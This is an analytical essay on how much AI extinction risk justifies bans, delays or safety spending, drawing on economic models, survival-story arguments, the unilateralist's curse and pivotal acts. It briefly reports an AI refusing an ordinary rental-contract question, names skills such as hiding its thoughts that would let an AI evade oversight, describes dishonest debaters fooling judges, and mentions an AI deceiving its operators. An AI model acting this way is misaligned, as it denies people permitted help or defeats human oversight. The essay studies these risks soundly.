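How long society should run the AI depends on risk aversion, which economists express as a number. At 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. At 2, well-being can't rise above a fixed ceiling, however much a person consumes. If running the AI carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, a society with risk aversion of 1 should run it for 40 years. Consumption grows 55-fold in that time, and the cumulative chance of extinction is about one in three. With risk aversion of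 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the cumulative risk is 4%.

Jones then considers a case in which AI either kills everyone at the moment it is introduced or never does. Without AI, consumption in the model grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting under three assumptions about what a successful AI would bring.

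| Risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | Growth of 10% and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When well-being has a ceiling, even infinite wealth justifies little risk. Longer life directly offsets the danger, so it justifies far more. A person gives up some chance of living in return for more years if they survive. Jones finds the results for risk aversion of 1 or below unappealing, because in the model any risk short of certain extinction would then be worth taking for infinite consumption. Most economic research uses values above 1.

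Caring more about the future can either raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. Jones lowers the discount rate in the case of infinite consumption and risk aversion of 3. If AI does nothing for health, the acceptable risk drops from 2.6% to 0.9%, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 27% to 91%, because future people would also live longer.

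*The Economics of p(doom)* asks a similar question and gets a much wider range of answers. With growth of 30% a year and a 3% discount rate, the acceptable risk of immediate extinction is 45% at risk aversion of 1, about 0.28% at 1.5 and about 0.001% at 2. The last two figures depend on how the model values life today, which weakens them as an argument against building advanced AI. Its results imply that the model sets current consumption at roughly 47,000 times the bare minimum for survival. At risk aversion of 2, that makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, whereas Jones uses six. Someone who accepts the usual values for a year of life should give more weight to Jones's 4.9%.

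These cutoffs are break-even probabilities for an ideal ban, one that prevents every AI catastrophe and causes none. A real ban would do worse on both counts, so the risk would have to be higher to justify it. Jones leaves out the option of delaying AI until it is safer, which might sacrifice much less of its benefit than a permanent ban. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the risk of extinction is worse, and counting it as worse would lower the cutoffs.

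### The case for counting lives lost to delay

Bostrom, a philosopher who helped bring the dangers of superintelligence to public attention, has made the strongest case for counting the harm of delaying it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

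The simplest version of the argument considers only people alive now. They have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, they would live for about 1,400 more years. Launching superintelligence at once, with a probability *x* of killing everyone, raises average life expectancy if:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

That is true for any *x* below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

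This compares launching now with never launching, but most people who want a delay do not want a permanent one. Bostrom's later models therefore let the risk fall as safety research advances. Under the same mortality assumptions, about 22% of people alive today would die during a ten-year delay. If the initial risk were 20%, even eliminating it would not make up for those deaths. If it were 50%, the delay would be worthwhile only if it brought the risk below about 37%.

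Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. A long wait isn't worthwhile if safety research moves very fast, because the risk soon falls, or very slowly, because waiting barely reduces it. In the basic model, discounting the future favours waiting longer, because the centuries of extra life the technology could bring count for less. In many versions, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, while researchers can test the actual system.

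The argument depends heavily on counting only people who already exist. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from living, and Bostrom leaves their interests for later work. Counting them makes the loss from a failed launch much larger and the loss from waiting comparatively small. Binder's earlier *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) suggests that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger risks.

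### Going slowly in order to learn

Jones's models treat the risk as known. In practice, people may learn more about it as they use the technology, which gives them a reason to start slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) models an economy in which each sector decides when to switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and if it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back.

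The main example starts with a 20% chance that a disaster lies ahead. If there is one, it arrives after 20 years on average, half of the sectors using the technology cannot stop using it, and the damage is one to five times what each sector produces. Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one is coming, which by Bayes' rule falls to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. Sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should adopt first, and the rest should follow as the chance of one falls.

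In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, even planners who are neutral about risk take about 40 years to adopt the technology fully if it grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth justifies more caution because they assume that a more capable technology does more harm when it goes wrong. It also means that a short delay loses less of the total benefit, since most of that benefit lies far in the future. If the damage from a disaster is smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth justifies quicker adoption instead.

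In this model, private companies would adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on use could correct this if it varied by sector. A simpler rule would let low-risk sectors adopt freely and keep the technology out of high-risk ones until it has a longer safety record.

The 40 to 60 years is not a forecast for AI, because the disasters in the model include mass unemployment and disinformation, and the model assumes that enough of the economy survives to switch back. It also assumes that good news arrives at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people how to avoid harm, which would favour some experimentation, or might itself increase the danger.

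In the model in *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), people can learn about a technology both by waiting and by using it. A company may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator can get the best worst-case result with a speed limit that caps how far the technology may expand in each period and changes as evidence comes in. The company is free to go more slowly if it learns something worrying. The guarantee holds even if the regulator is wrong about what the company knows or wants, but it does not protect against a bad estimate of the danger, because the regulator sets the limit using its own beliefs about whether the technology is harmful.

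### How much should governments spend?

Even if AI development goes ahead, a government can pay to make it safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones starts with the roughly $10 million value that American agencies place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk, though Jones does not suggest this was the ideal amount.

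The main example assumes that society will face a 1% chance of extinction once, after ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's output would eliminate a quarter of it. If only the lives of people alive today count, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Giving some weight to one future generation raises the best annual spending to 29.5% of output.

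Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output a year, but in a third of the runs it was zero. In the main example, the first dollar of spending buys about three dollars' worth of safety. It would buy only 30 cents' worth if the initial risk were 0.1%, and 60 cents' worth if the risk were still 1% but spending could eliminate at most a tenth of it. A government that took the danger seriously could therefore still be right to spend nothing, if it had no effective way to reduce the risk.

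Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes, even for people who don't care about the distant future. They add that arguments based on the interests of all future people would justify extreme sacrifices today, which democratic governments cannot demand. But Jones's model assumes that spending on safety never makes AI more dangerous (*h* is zero in the break-even rule). That may be reasonable for a research grant, but it is a poor assumption for a ban, so a large optimal safety budget is not evidence that a ban would help.

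### Does the exact probability matter?

Some people who take the danger seriously think that once p(doom) is above about 1%, debating the exact figure wastes time. *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* argues that even a 1% chance of catastrophe this century would make AI the largest existential risk, because nuclear war, pandemics and other threats seem less likely to end civilisation. It also argues that much the same safety projects would be useful at 1% as at 99%, since people should try as many things as possible, and quickly.

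The break-even rule supports this view for measures that rarely do harm. If a research programme saved 5% of the doomed cases and ruined one in 10,000 of the safe ones, its break-even probability would be 0.2%. Everyone with an estimate above 1% could support it if it was cheap. The exact value of *p* may not matter for stronger measures either. The moderate measure is the best of the three options for any *p* from about 5% to 42%, so an official who estimates 10% and one who estimates 35% should both choose it. Near the upper end of that range, a wrong choice adds little risk. At a *p* of 45%, the drastic measure leaves a risk of 34.5% and the moderate one leaves 36.6%.

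The argument's mistake is treating all probabilities between 1% and 99% as equivalent. At 1%, the moderate measure nearly doubles the risk. At 90%, the risk is 33 percentage points higher with the moderate measure than with the drastic one. People's estimates are spread across this whole range. The 3% median of the experts in the 2022 tournament is below the moderate measure's break-even probability, the safety leaders' 25% is well above it, and at Yudkowsky's near-certainty the drastic measure is the better choice.

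Small differences in risk can also change which policy is best. In Jones's first model with risk aversion of 1, society should run the AI for 40 years if the yearly risk is 1%, but shut it down immediately if the risk is 2%. With this growth rate, the switch to immediate shutdown comes at about 1.7%, and nobody can estimate the risk precisely enough to say whether it is above or below that level. The best level of spending changes more gradually. In Jones's later model, it rises from 8.3% to 23.2% of output when the assumed extinction risk rises from 0.5% to 2%.

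One person who replied to the argument works on setting priorities and would rather have widely credible estimates than billions of dollars for reducing risk. They pointed out that estimates can determine whether an action helps or harms. For example, a government deciding whether to race a rival to advanced AI has to compare the danger of the rival getting there first with the danger of an accident caused by hurrying. Racing may make the world safer if accidents are unlikely, but it makes the world more dangerous if they are likely.

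Another participant thought it more useful to know how much people can change the risk than how large it is. Someone replied that cutting the risk from 10% to 1% or from 99% to 90% would make the expected value of the future ten times greater. That is wrong for the first cut, which raises the chance of survival only from 90% to 99%. But both cuts add nine percentage points to the chance of survival, so they are equally valuable if the future is worth the same in each case. The initial risk still limits the possible reduction, because no measure can take nine points off a risk of 1%.

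An official with a limited research budget could use the rule to decide what to study. Suppose the official's estimate of *p* is 20%, give or take five points. With the figures above, the moderate measure is the best choice across that whole range, so a more precise estimate of *p* would not change the decision. But if the drastic measure ruined 10% of the safe cases instead of 30%, it would leave a risk of 16%, slightly below the moderate measure's 16.8%. Research on how the drastic measure might backfire would therefore be more useful to the official than another survey of p(doom).

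## Why can a very low estimate lead to a poor choice?

Someone who puts the default chance of catastrophe at 1% should reject both example measures under the break-even rule, because each would raise the risk. Inaction can therefore be the right conclusion. But people who think the risk is low often reach that conclusion without applying the rule. They treat the small probability as zero, wait for proof of danger, or assume that governments can add precautions later.

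### Treating a small probability as zero

About eight billion people are alive, so a 1% chance of human extinction means 80 million deaths in expectation, more than the population of France. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) calculates that lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

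Gowers says he long avoided the subject, partly because he feared it would impose moral duties on him. When he debated it in January 2025, his main argument was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now regards his old arguments as "layer-1", meaning that they occur to newcomers and already have well-known answers. Those answers may be wrong too, and Gowers remains very unsure how worried to be. But someone who has never heard the answers has little basis for rounding the risk down to zero.

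Even a careful estimate may be wrong, and wrongly rejecting a measure can do more harm than wrongly adopting it. Suppose Gita believes that the default risk is 1% and rejects the moderate measure of compulsory testing and slower development. If she is right, she avoids adding 0.8 percentage points to the risk. If the true figure is 20%, she forgoes a cut of 3.2 points, from 20% to 16.8%, which is about four times as large as the increase she would have avoided.

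Gita's doubts alone are not enough reason to adopt the measure. If she gives a 5% chance to the higher figure, her overall probability is about 2%, and the measure would still raise the risk. She should change her mind only if she gives the higher figure at least about a one in five chance. At one in five, her overall probability would be 4.8%, the measure's break-even point, even though she would still think 1% the most likely figure.

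### Waiting for proof

Officials who want proof before they act face the evidence dilemma, in which early action may entrench bad rules and delay may leave people exposed. Bengio and colleagues attribute it to AI capabilities changing faster than researchers can collect and assess evidence about their effects. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep important information private.

A two-year study of what AI agents can do could be out of date before it was published. At the rate of progress the United Nations panel cites, agents would by then handle tasks 11 to 64 times as long as those they could handle when the study began.

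Requiring proof before acting also favours dangers that are easier to document, regardless of their size. Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence about harms from AI-generated media, which people can observe and count. For dangers that depend on future capabilities, researchers have to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. A government that acted only on robust evidence would regulate fake videos and do nothing about loss of control, whether the chance of losing control was 0.1% or 30%.

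In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. This rough figure reflects several basic disputes about AI that he expects to remain open until it is too late to change course, and he wants a pause now. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), Irving argues that an AI system would need only four skills to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts, and planning in coordination with other agents. He considers these very close to what companies already train their systems to do.

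Irving told the non-profit 80,000 Hours that he distrusts present evidence because researchers can study only existing systems, which are still weaker than people in many respects, and because good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another. At Google DeepMind, he worked on a model called Sparrow that had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions. After his team also trained it on poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

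Reassuring evidence can also be false. Some developers hope to supervise very capable AI by having two systems debate in front of a judge. Irving described an experiment at OpenAI in which people played all the roles, debating the answers to physics problems before a judge who did not know them. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could locate the flaw. A similar debate between AI systems might convince an official that a dangerous plan was safe.

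Irving's interviewer replied that Sparrow was a weak model from around 2022, and that more capable models should behave well more consistently. Irving agreed that this might be true, but said developers were relying too heavily on that expectation. He had recently asked a much newer model about his rental contract, and it had refused to help because it mistook the question for something like a cyberattack.

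These examples support Irving's claim about proof better than they support his 50% estimate, because unresolved disputes do not by themselves make the odds even. If a catastrophe required four things to go wrong, and each had a 50% chance of happening once the previous ones had, its probability would be about 6%. Even at 6%, waiting for proof would be a mistake if a useful measure were available and the proof was likely to arrive too late.

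### Assuming that precautions can come later

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related problem, now called the *Collingridge dilemma*, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The evidence dilemma concerns how much officials know, while the Collingridge dilemma also includes their power to act, which shrinks as they learn.

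Some AI decisions leave no later chance to act. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Other decisions gradually become harder to reverse. If a hospital replaces its booking staff with an AI system, it can switch the system off in the first week, but after five years it may have nobody left who can do the job.

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) worked out the value of keeping a choice open when development, such as building on wild land, is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain. A planner who waits can still build later, but cannot restore the wilderness after building. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, defines *quasi-option value* as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

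Suppose a company wants to publish an open-weight model. If the model is safe, publishing it brings benefits worth 10. If it is dangerous, publishing it does harm worth 60. The chance that it is dangerous is 10%, so publishing now has an expected value of:

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would therefore favour publication. But suppose that a year of testing would reveal whether the model is dangerous, and that the delay would reduce the benefits from 10 to 9. If the company waited and published only if the model proved safe, the expected value would be 0.9 × 9, or 8.1. If it waited but published regardless of the results, the expected value would be only 2.1. The difference of 6 is the quasi-option value.

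The result depends on learning something during the delay. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not anyone built on the land. If the company could learn about the danger only by releasing its model, a year's wait would lower the expected value from 3 to 2.1. A company can sometimes avoid this choice by offering the model through its own servers, so that it can learn from use and still withdraw the model.

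This condition is a problem for Irving, because if nobody can settle the main disputes before superhuman AI exists, people will learn little during a pause, and it will lose much of its option value. He answers that researchers can learn about such systems in advance through mathematics and small experiments, for example by proving that a method of oversight works in a simplified model. He says that no current method has been proved to work at scale. The case for pausing now depends partly on how much this research can achieve, and Irving is chief scientist of Resolution, an organisation that does it.

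Option value can also count against regulation, because the losses a policy causes may be as irreversible as the harm it prevents. Suppose a permanent ban on advanced AI would prevent harm worth 60 if the AI is dangerous, which has a 20% chance, and would lose benefits worth 10 if it is not. The ban has an expected value of 0.2 × 60 − 0.8 × 10, or 4, so passing it now is better than never passing it. But if a year of research would show whether the AI is dangerous, and no harm could occur in the meantime, a government could wait and ban it only if it proved dangerous. Waiting would then have an expected value of 0.2 × 60, or 12.

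Waiting is worse than banning at once, however, if more than two-thirds of the harm that the ban would prevent would become unavoidable during that year. An official who invokes option value therefore has to judge whether the regulation or the technology would be harder to undo. Legislators can repeal most laws but cannot reverse extinction, although repeal would not recover lost years of medical research or revive people who died for want of a treatment.

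### What a low estimate assumes

Arguments about AI risk usually start by asking how a catastrophe would happen, which leaves sceptics free to pick out the weakest step. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask instead how people would survive. They identify four "survival stories" and raise a challenge to each:

- In a *technical plateau*, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. The challenge is that capabilities have been rising fast, with a great deal of talent and money behind them.
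- In a *cultural plateau*, humanity bans the research that would make AI so powerful. The challenge is that the whole world would have to agree, although each country would gain by continuing.
- With *alignment*, powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity. The challenge is that people and AI systems will compete for resources, and that people plan to control the systems.
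- With *oversight*, people reliably detect and disable any system that has destructive goals. The challenge is that ever more powerful systems need ever more reliable safeguards, and there are limits to how reliable people can make them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. To estimate the probability of this, a person multiplies the chance that the first story fails by the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on through the fourth. The table does this for four invented sets of beliefs. Each percentage is the chance that a story holds if those to its left have failed.

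| Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Probability of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.3% |
| 50% | 10% | 50% | 50% | 11.3% |
| 68% | 68% | 68% | 68% | 1.0% |
| 96% | 10% | 50% | 50% | 0.9% |

A person who estimates 1% must therefore be fairly confident of every story or almost certain of one. The chance that one story holds can also depend on whether others have failed. Someone might give oversight a 68% chance in general but only 30% if alignment has already failed, since the same poor understanding of AI could cause both to fail. With the other three stories at 68%, the probability of destruction would rise from about 1% to about 2.3%.

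The reasons for a low estimate affect what it implies for policy. Cappelen and colleagues observe that a technical plateau requires very little of anyone, whereas a ban or reliable oversight takes work. If Hugo puts the risk at 1% because he expects governments to insist on strict monitoring, he can't use the 1% as an argument against monitoring, because it already assumes the monitoring and so is not his default probability.

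Cappelen and colleagues conclude that it takes unreasonable confidence to rule out any significant risk. Their estimates cover extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices over the next few thousand years. A person could accept a fairly high figure for that range of outcomes and that period, and still think that the risk this century is well below 1%.

The method can also exaggerate the risk by leaving out ways to survive. The philosopher Leonard Dung gives the example of a world with many superhuman AI systems, none of which can take over because the others would stop it. A similar check explains why no human being has destroyed humanity. If this fifth story had an even chance of holding when the other four failed, it would halve every probability in the table. Dung treats the method's result as an upper bound. Arguments that describe particular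 routes to disaster give a lower bound, since they may leave out other routes, and he recommends using both. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

In their replies to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept in principle that their method gives an upper bound, but they doubt that the bound is far too high. They compare the method to listing the reasons a friend might miss a party, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The list may be incomplete, but it would be odd if the real reason was usually something else. The comparison is weak because people know from experience why friends miss parties, but have no experience of a civilisation encountering superhuman AI.

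Another philosopher, Rory Svarc, asks how strong a challenge to a survival story must be to count as significant. He also defends alignment by pointing out that countries have conflicting goals yet seldom destroy one another. Cappelen and colleagues answer that deterrence keeps the peace between countries of comparable strength, and that people may be unable to deter a vastly more powerful AI. They add that their argument about AI systems seeking power need only lower the chance of alignment by a few percentage points. Reductions that small would not refute a low estimate. If the challenges lowered each of the four 68% chances to 63%, the risk would rise from 1% to 1.9%, still below the moderate measure's break-even point. To reach that point, they would have to lower each chance to about 53%.

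According to Cappelen and colleagues, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that a rule against taking large risks might never apply to dangers that build up slowly, because each development may raise the chance of harm only slightly. If each of 100 releases carried a 0.2% chance of catastrophe, a regulator who treated 0.2% as zero would approve them all, and the total risk would be about 18%.

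### The case for doing little

Some sceptics think that multiplying a small probability by billions of lives is a trick. They compare it to *Pascal's mugging*, a thought experiment in which an unarmed stranger asks for a wallet and promises to save 10²⁰ lives by magic in return. Even if the chance of this is only one in 10¹⁵, handing over the wallet saves 100,000 lives in expectation. The stranger can overcome any doubt by promising more. Most people think it would be foolish to pay, though philosophers disagree about why.

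The comparison fails for a 1% risk to eight billion people. Homeowners insure against fires that have a smaller chance than that of happening in any given year, and eight billion is the number of people actually alive. The comparison fits better when someone estimates the risk at one in a billion and is asked to make sacrifices for trillions of possible future people. Cases in between are harder to judge. Someone who estimates 0.01% may have no basis for choosing that figure over one a thousand times smaller, and multiplying the estimate by a huge number does not make it more reliable.

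A plan to reduce the risk can resemble Pascal's mugging even if the risk itself is high. Someone may reasonably put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still refuse to fund a project with a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing it.

Many other dangers also need money and attention. If a government spent 5% of national output on each of ten dangers with a 1% chance of disaster, it would use up half of everything the country produced, so it has to compare what its spending would achieve. Suppose a health programme saves one life for every $5,000, so that $1 billion saves 200,000 lives. To save as many people now alive in expectation, $1 billion spent on AI safety would have to lower the chance of extinction by 0.0025 percentage points. That is 1/400 of the risk if the risk is 1%, but a quarter of it if the risk is 0.01%, and few research programmes could be expected to achieve a reduction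 that large.

If a measure delays AI, the lost benefits may matter more than the financial cost. *Altman sets AI's harm threshold as checking moves outward* (Linford, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for broad access to AI. That is easiest to defend for harms people can recover from, such as fraud. Sceptics can make a stronger argument from Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day. At that rate, 80 million people, or 1% of the world's population, die in about 470 days. If advanced AI would prevent all those deaths, a delay of more than about 15 months would lead to more deaths than it prevented, even if it eliminated a 1% risk of extinction. If AI would prevent only a tenth of them, the limit would be almost 13 years. Like Bostrom's argument, the calculation leaves out future generations.

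Finally, the low estimate may be right. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Alex Bates's best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%. He allows for uncertainty at each step of the argument and finds it more likely than not that the risk is below 3%. If 1.6% is the correct default probability, the moderate measure would raise the risk to about 2.3%, and a government would be right to reject it.

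Other sceptics reject the premise that AI could become so capable. In *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, Cory Doctorow (writing as mostlysignssomeportents, 2026) does not think that current techniques will lead to intelligence, and calls the worry at best a distraction. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball argues that the AI industry imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. A company's motives are a reason to distrust its warnings, but they do not show that the danger is unreal. A system that can hack, deceive and plan could also do harm whether or not it counts as intelligent.

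Even a sceptic who is right about the odds may have reason to support cheap precautions that seldom do harm. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is far too low to justify the moderate measure, but above the 0.2% at which the example research programme breaks even. At 0.38%, that programme would save about 720,000 lives in expectation.

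## Why can a very high estimate lead to a poor choice?

If the default risk is estimated at 90%, the break-even rule favours the drastic example measure, a ban backed by military force. If the estimate is right, the ban would cut the risk to 39%, while the moderate measure would cut it only to 72.1%. But if the true risk is 10%, the ban would raise it to 31%, while the moderate measure would lower it to 8.9%.

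On these figures, wrongly choosing the moderate measure is the worse mistake. It adds 33 percentage points to the risk if the true figure is 90%, whereas wrongly choosing the drastic measure adds 22 points if the true figure is 10%. Suppose Ines thinks the true figure is one of these two. She should choose the drastic measure if she thinks there is more than about a 40% chance that it is 90%, so the possibility that she is wrong is not enough to rule that measure out. But this rule assumes that she has judged the measure's effects correctly, and a high estimate can make people careless about those effects.

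### Side effects look small beside extinction

If Ines is sure of the 90%, nothing she learns about the drastic measure's side effects can change her choice. Even if it ruined every safe case, it would leave a risk of 46%, below the moderate measure's 72.1%. So she has little reason to find out whether it ruins 30% of the safe cases or all of them. But if the true default risk is 10%, ruining 30% of the safe cases would leave a risk of 31%, and ruining all of them would leave a risk of 94%.

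A very high estimate of extinction risk can make a war look minor in the same way. Yudkowsky wrote in a 2023 Time article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, that governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of a worldwide halt, and should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Suppose a strike had a 10% chance of starting a war that killed 500 million people, which is 50 million deaths in expectation. If the data centre had a 90% chance of causing extinction, destroying it would save 7.2 billion lives in expectation. Even at 1%, it would save 80 million. The expected deaths from war would exceed the expected lives saved only if the chance of extinction were below about 0.6%.

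The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the strike removes the danger. If another country would build the same system a year later, the strike might save hardly anyone. A person with a high estimate should therefore check most carefully whether a measure works. If the drastic measure prevented only 10% of the cases that would otherwise end in catastrophe, instead of 60%, Ines would face a risk of 84%, and the moderate measure would be better.

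### The unilateralist's curse

Secrecy and rule-breaking can also seem excusable to someone who expects extinction and thinks that the law is too slow to prevent it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why good intentions are a poor safeguard here. Suppose ten people could each take a step that would in fact do harm, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it to be good. The chance that at least one of them acts is:

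1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

None of the ten has to be selfish or biased for the group to do harm. One mistaken person is enough, and the chance of having one grows with the number of people able to act. In 1859 many Australians could have introduced wild rabbits. One landowner, Thomas Austin, decided that a few would do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

In the general model, each person's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error, and people act if their estimate is above zero. If the true value is one standard deviation of error below zero, a single person wrongly acts about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%. The person who acts is the one who views the action most favourably. For a drastic step against AI, that is likely to be whoever has the highest p(doom) or is least concerned about the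 side effects.

The curse also applies to people who think AI is safe. If ten companies each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be harmless, the chance that at least one of them releases it is again 65%. The curse can block good actions too. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of treaties that take effect only when every signatory ratifies them. If ten countries each have a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a useful AI treaty of this kind, the treaty will probably fail.

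Their remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They can share their evidence or require a higher estimate of the benefit before acting. In one version of the model, each of two people should act only if the action seems at least 0.54 standard deviations better than neutral, and each of four only if it seems at least one standard deviation better. People can also leave the decision to the law or a vote while keeping their own opinion. In the example of ten people, a majority would favour the harmful step in only about one in 7,000 votes. Microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until a conference could agree on safety rules.

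That figure depends on the errors being independent. People who worry about AI often read the same authors and may all make the same mistake. If they all made exactly the same errors, the chance that somebody acted would fall to 10%, but a vote would also go wrong 10% of the time.

Another objection is that people who act alone sometimes do good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most of the people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* notes that people often mention the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. Bostrom and colleagues reply to such examples that successful rebels may be easier to remember, and that a fair vote on the leak might have included outsiders. Ellsberg also gave the public information and let them decide what to do. An AI company employee who reveals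 a hidden danger does the same, whereas someone who destroys a data centre makes the decision for everyone.

### Pivotal acts

Some people who expect disaster have hoped for a *pivotal act*, a step by a single actor that stops all dangerous AI. Andrew Critch's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) describes a common version in which the first company to build AGI it can control uses it to shut down every other project by force. The company might hack its rivals and erase their data, release tiny robots to wreck their chips, or threaten them until they stop.

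The argument that the company must attack its rivals has two premises. The first is that AGI could cause human extinction if it does not share human values. The second is that if the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. Critch broadly accepts both premises but denies that the conclusion follows, because the company will probably develop other startling capabilities before it reaches AGI. It can show these to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and they can help to regulate the technology.

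Critch also thinks that planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone could carry it out. Employees change jobs, so rivals would hear of the plan, fear for their property and even their safety, and take more risks to finish first. Other organisations would be reluctant to cooperate. Inside the company, staff might suspect that colleagues with doubts were ready to betray the plan. Once the company had the technology, it might act rashly under pressure to use it before anyone could intervene. It would also be trusting an AI system to attack other people's property when that system might be deceiving it.

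Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable AI hardware by force in an emergency, such as electromagnetic pulses, in case an AI system escapes or a country builds one recklessly. But he objects to AI companies planning to build and control these weapons. In a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he suggests that many people and institutions could reach the same result through many smaller acts, which would require more coordination but involve less extreme risk.

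Readers replied that people usually turn to pivotal acts because they expect institutions to do nothing. One wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Another suspected that most supporters think a pivotal act is unlikely to work but that regulation is even less likely to. If so, the dispute is partly about how far evidence can influence governments, and some evidence on that question has emerged since 2022. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky recalls telling supporters of a proposed national ban on new data centres that superintelligence built abroad would be just as deadly. They later added limits on chip exports, and he was surprised by how sensible some politicians were. This supports Critch only modestly, because changing one proposal is far from reaching a worldwide agreement.

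### Does alarm cause a backlash?

Alarm can turn people against campaigners who work through politics. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, says this has already happened. In his account, some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024. They used language that sounded like religion or science fiction and demanded extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He thinks this made a backlash inevitable and left the issue polarised. By 2025, AI's opportunities were driving many political decisions, although he believed the real danger was closer than before.

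Amodei rejects the attitude that no action is too extreme when humanity's fate is at stake, saying it "simply leads to backlash". He also points out that regulations often worsen the problem they are meant to solve and coerce people whose scepticism may turn out to be right. He would start with limited rules and take much stronger action only if there were stronger evidence of imminent danger, though he later called for pacing. This approach faces the evidence dilemma, because that evidence may come too late. Amodei runs a company that strict rules would constrain, which is a reason to check his history.

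The timing fits his account. In March 2023, many well-known people signed a petition for a six-month pause in AI development. By May 2024, a columnist was arguing in Financial Advisor's *The AI Safety Movement Is Dead* that the movement had probably peaked with that petition. Some campaigners had also made proposals that were easy to criticize. According to Techdirt's *2024: AI Panic Flooded The Zone*, some proposed limits on computing power were so low that they would have banned Llama 2, a model that Meta released in 2023. If a campaign warns of doom beyond a certain threshold and AI passes it without disaster, people have a reason to discount the next warning.

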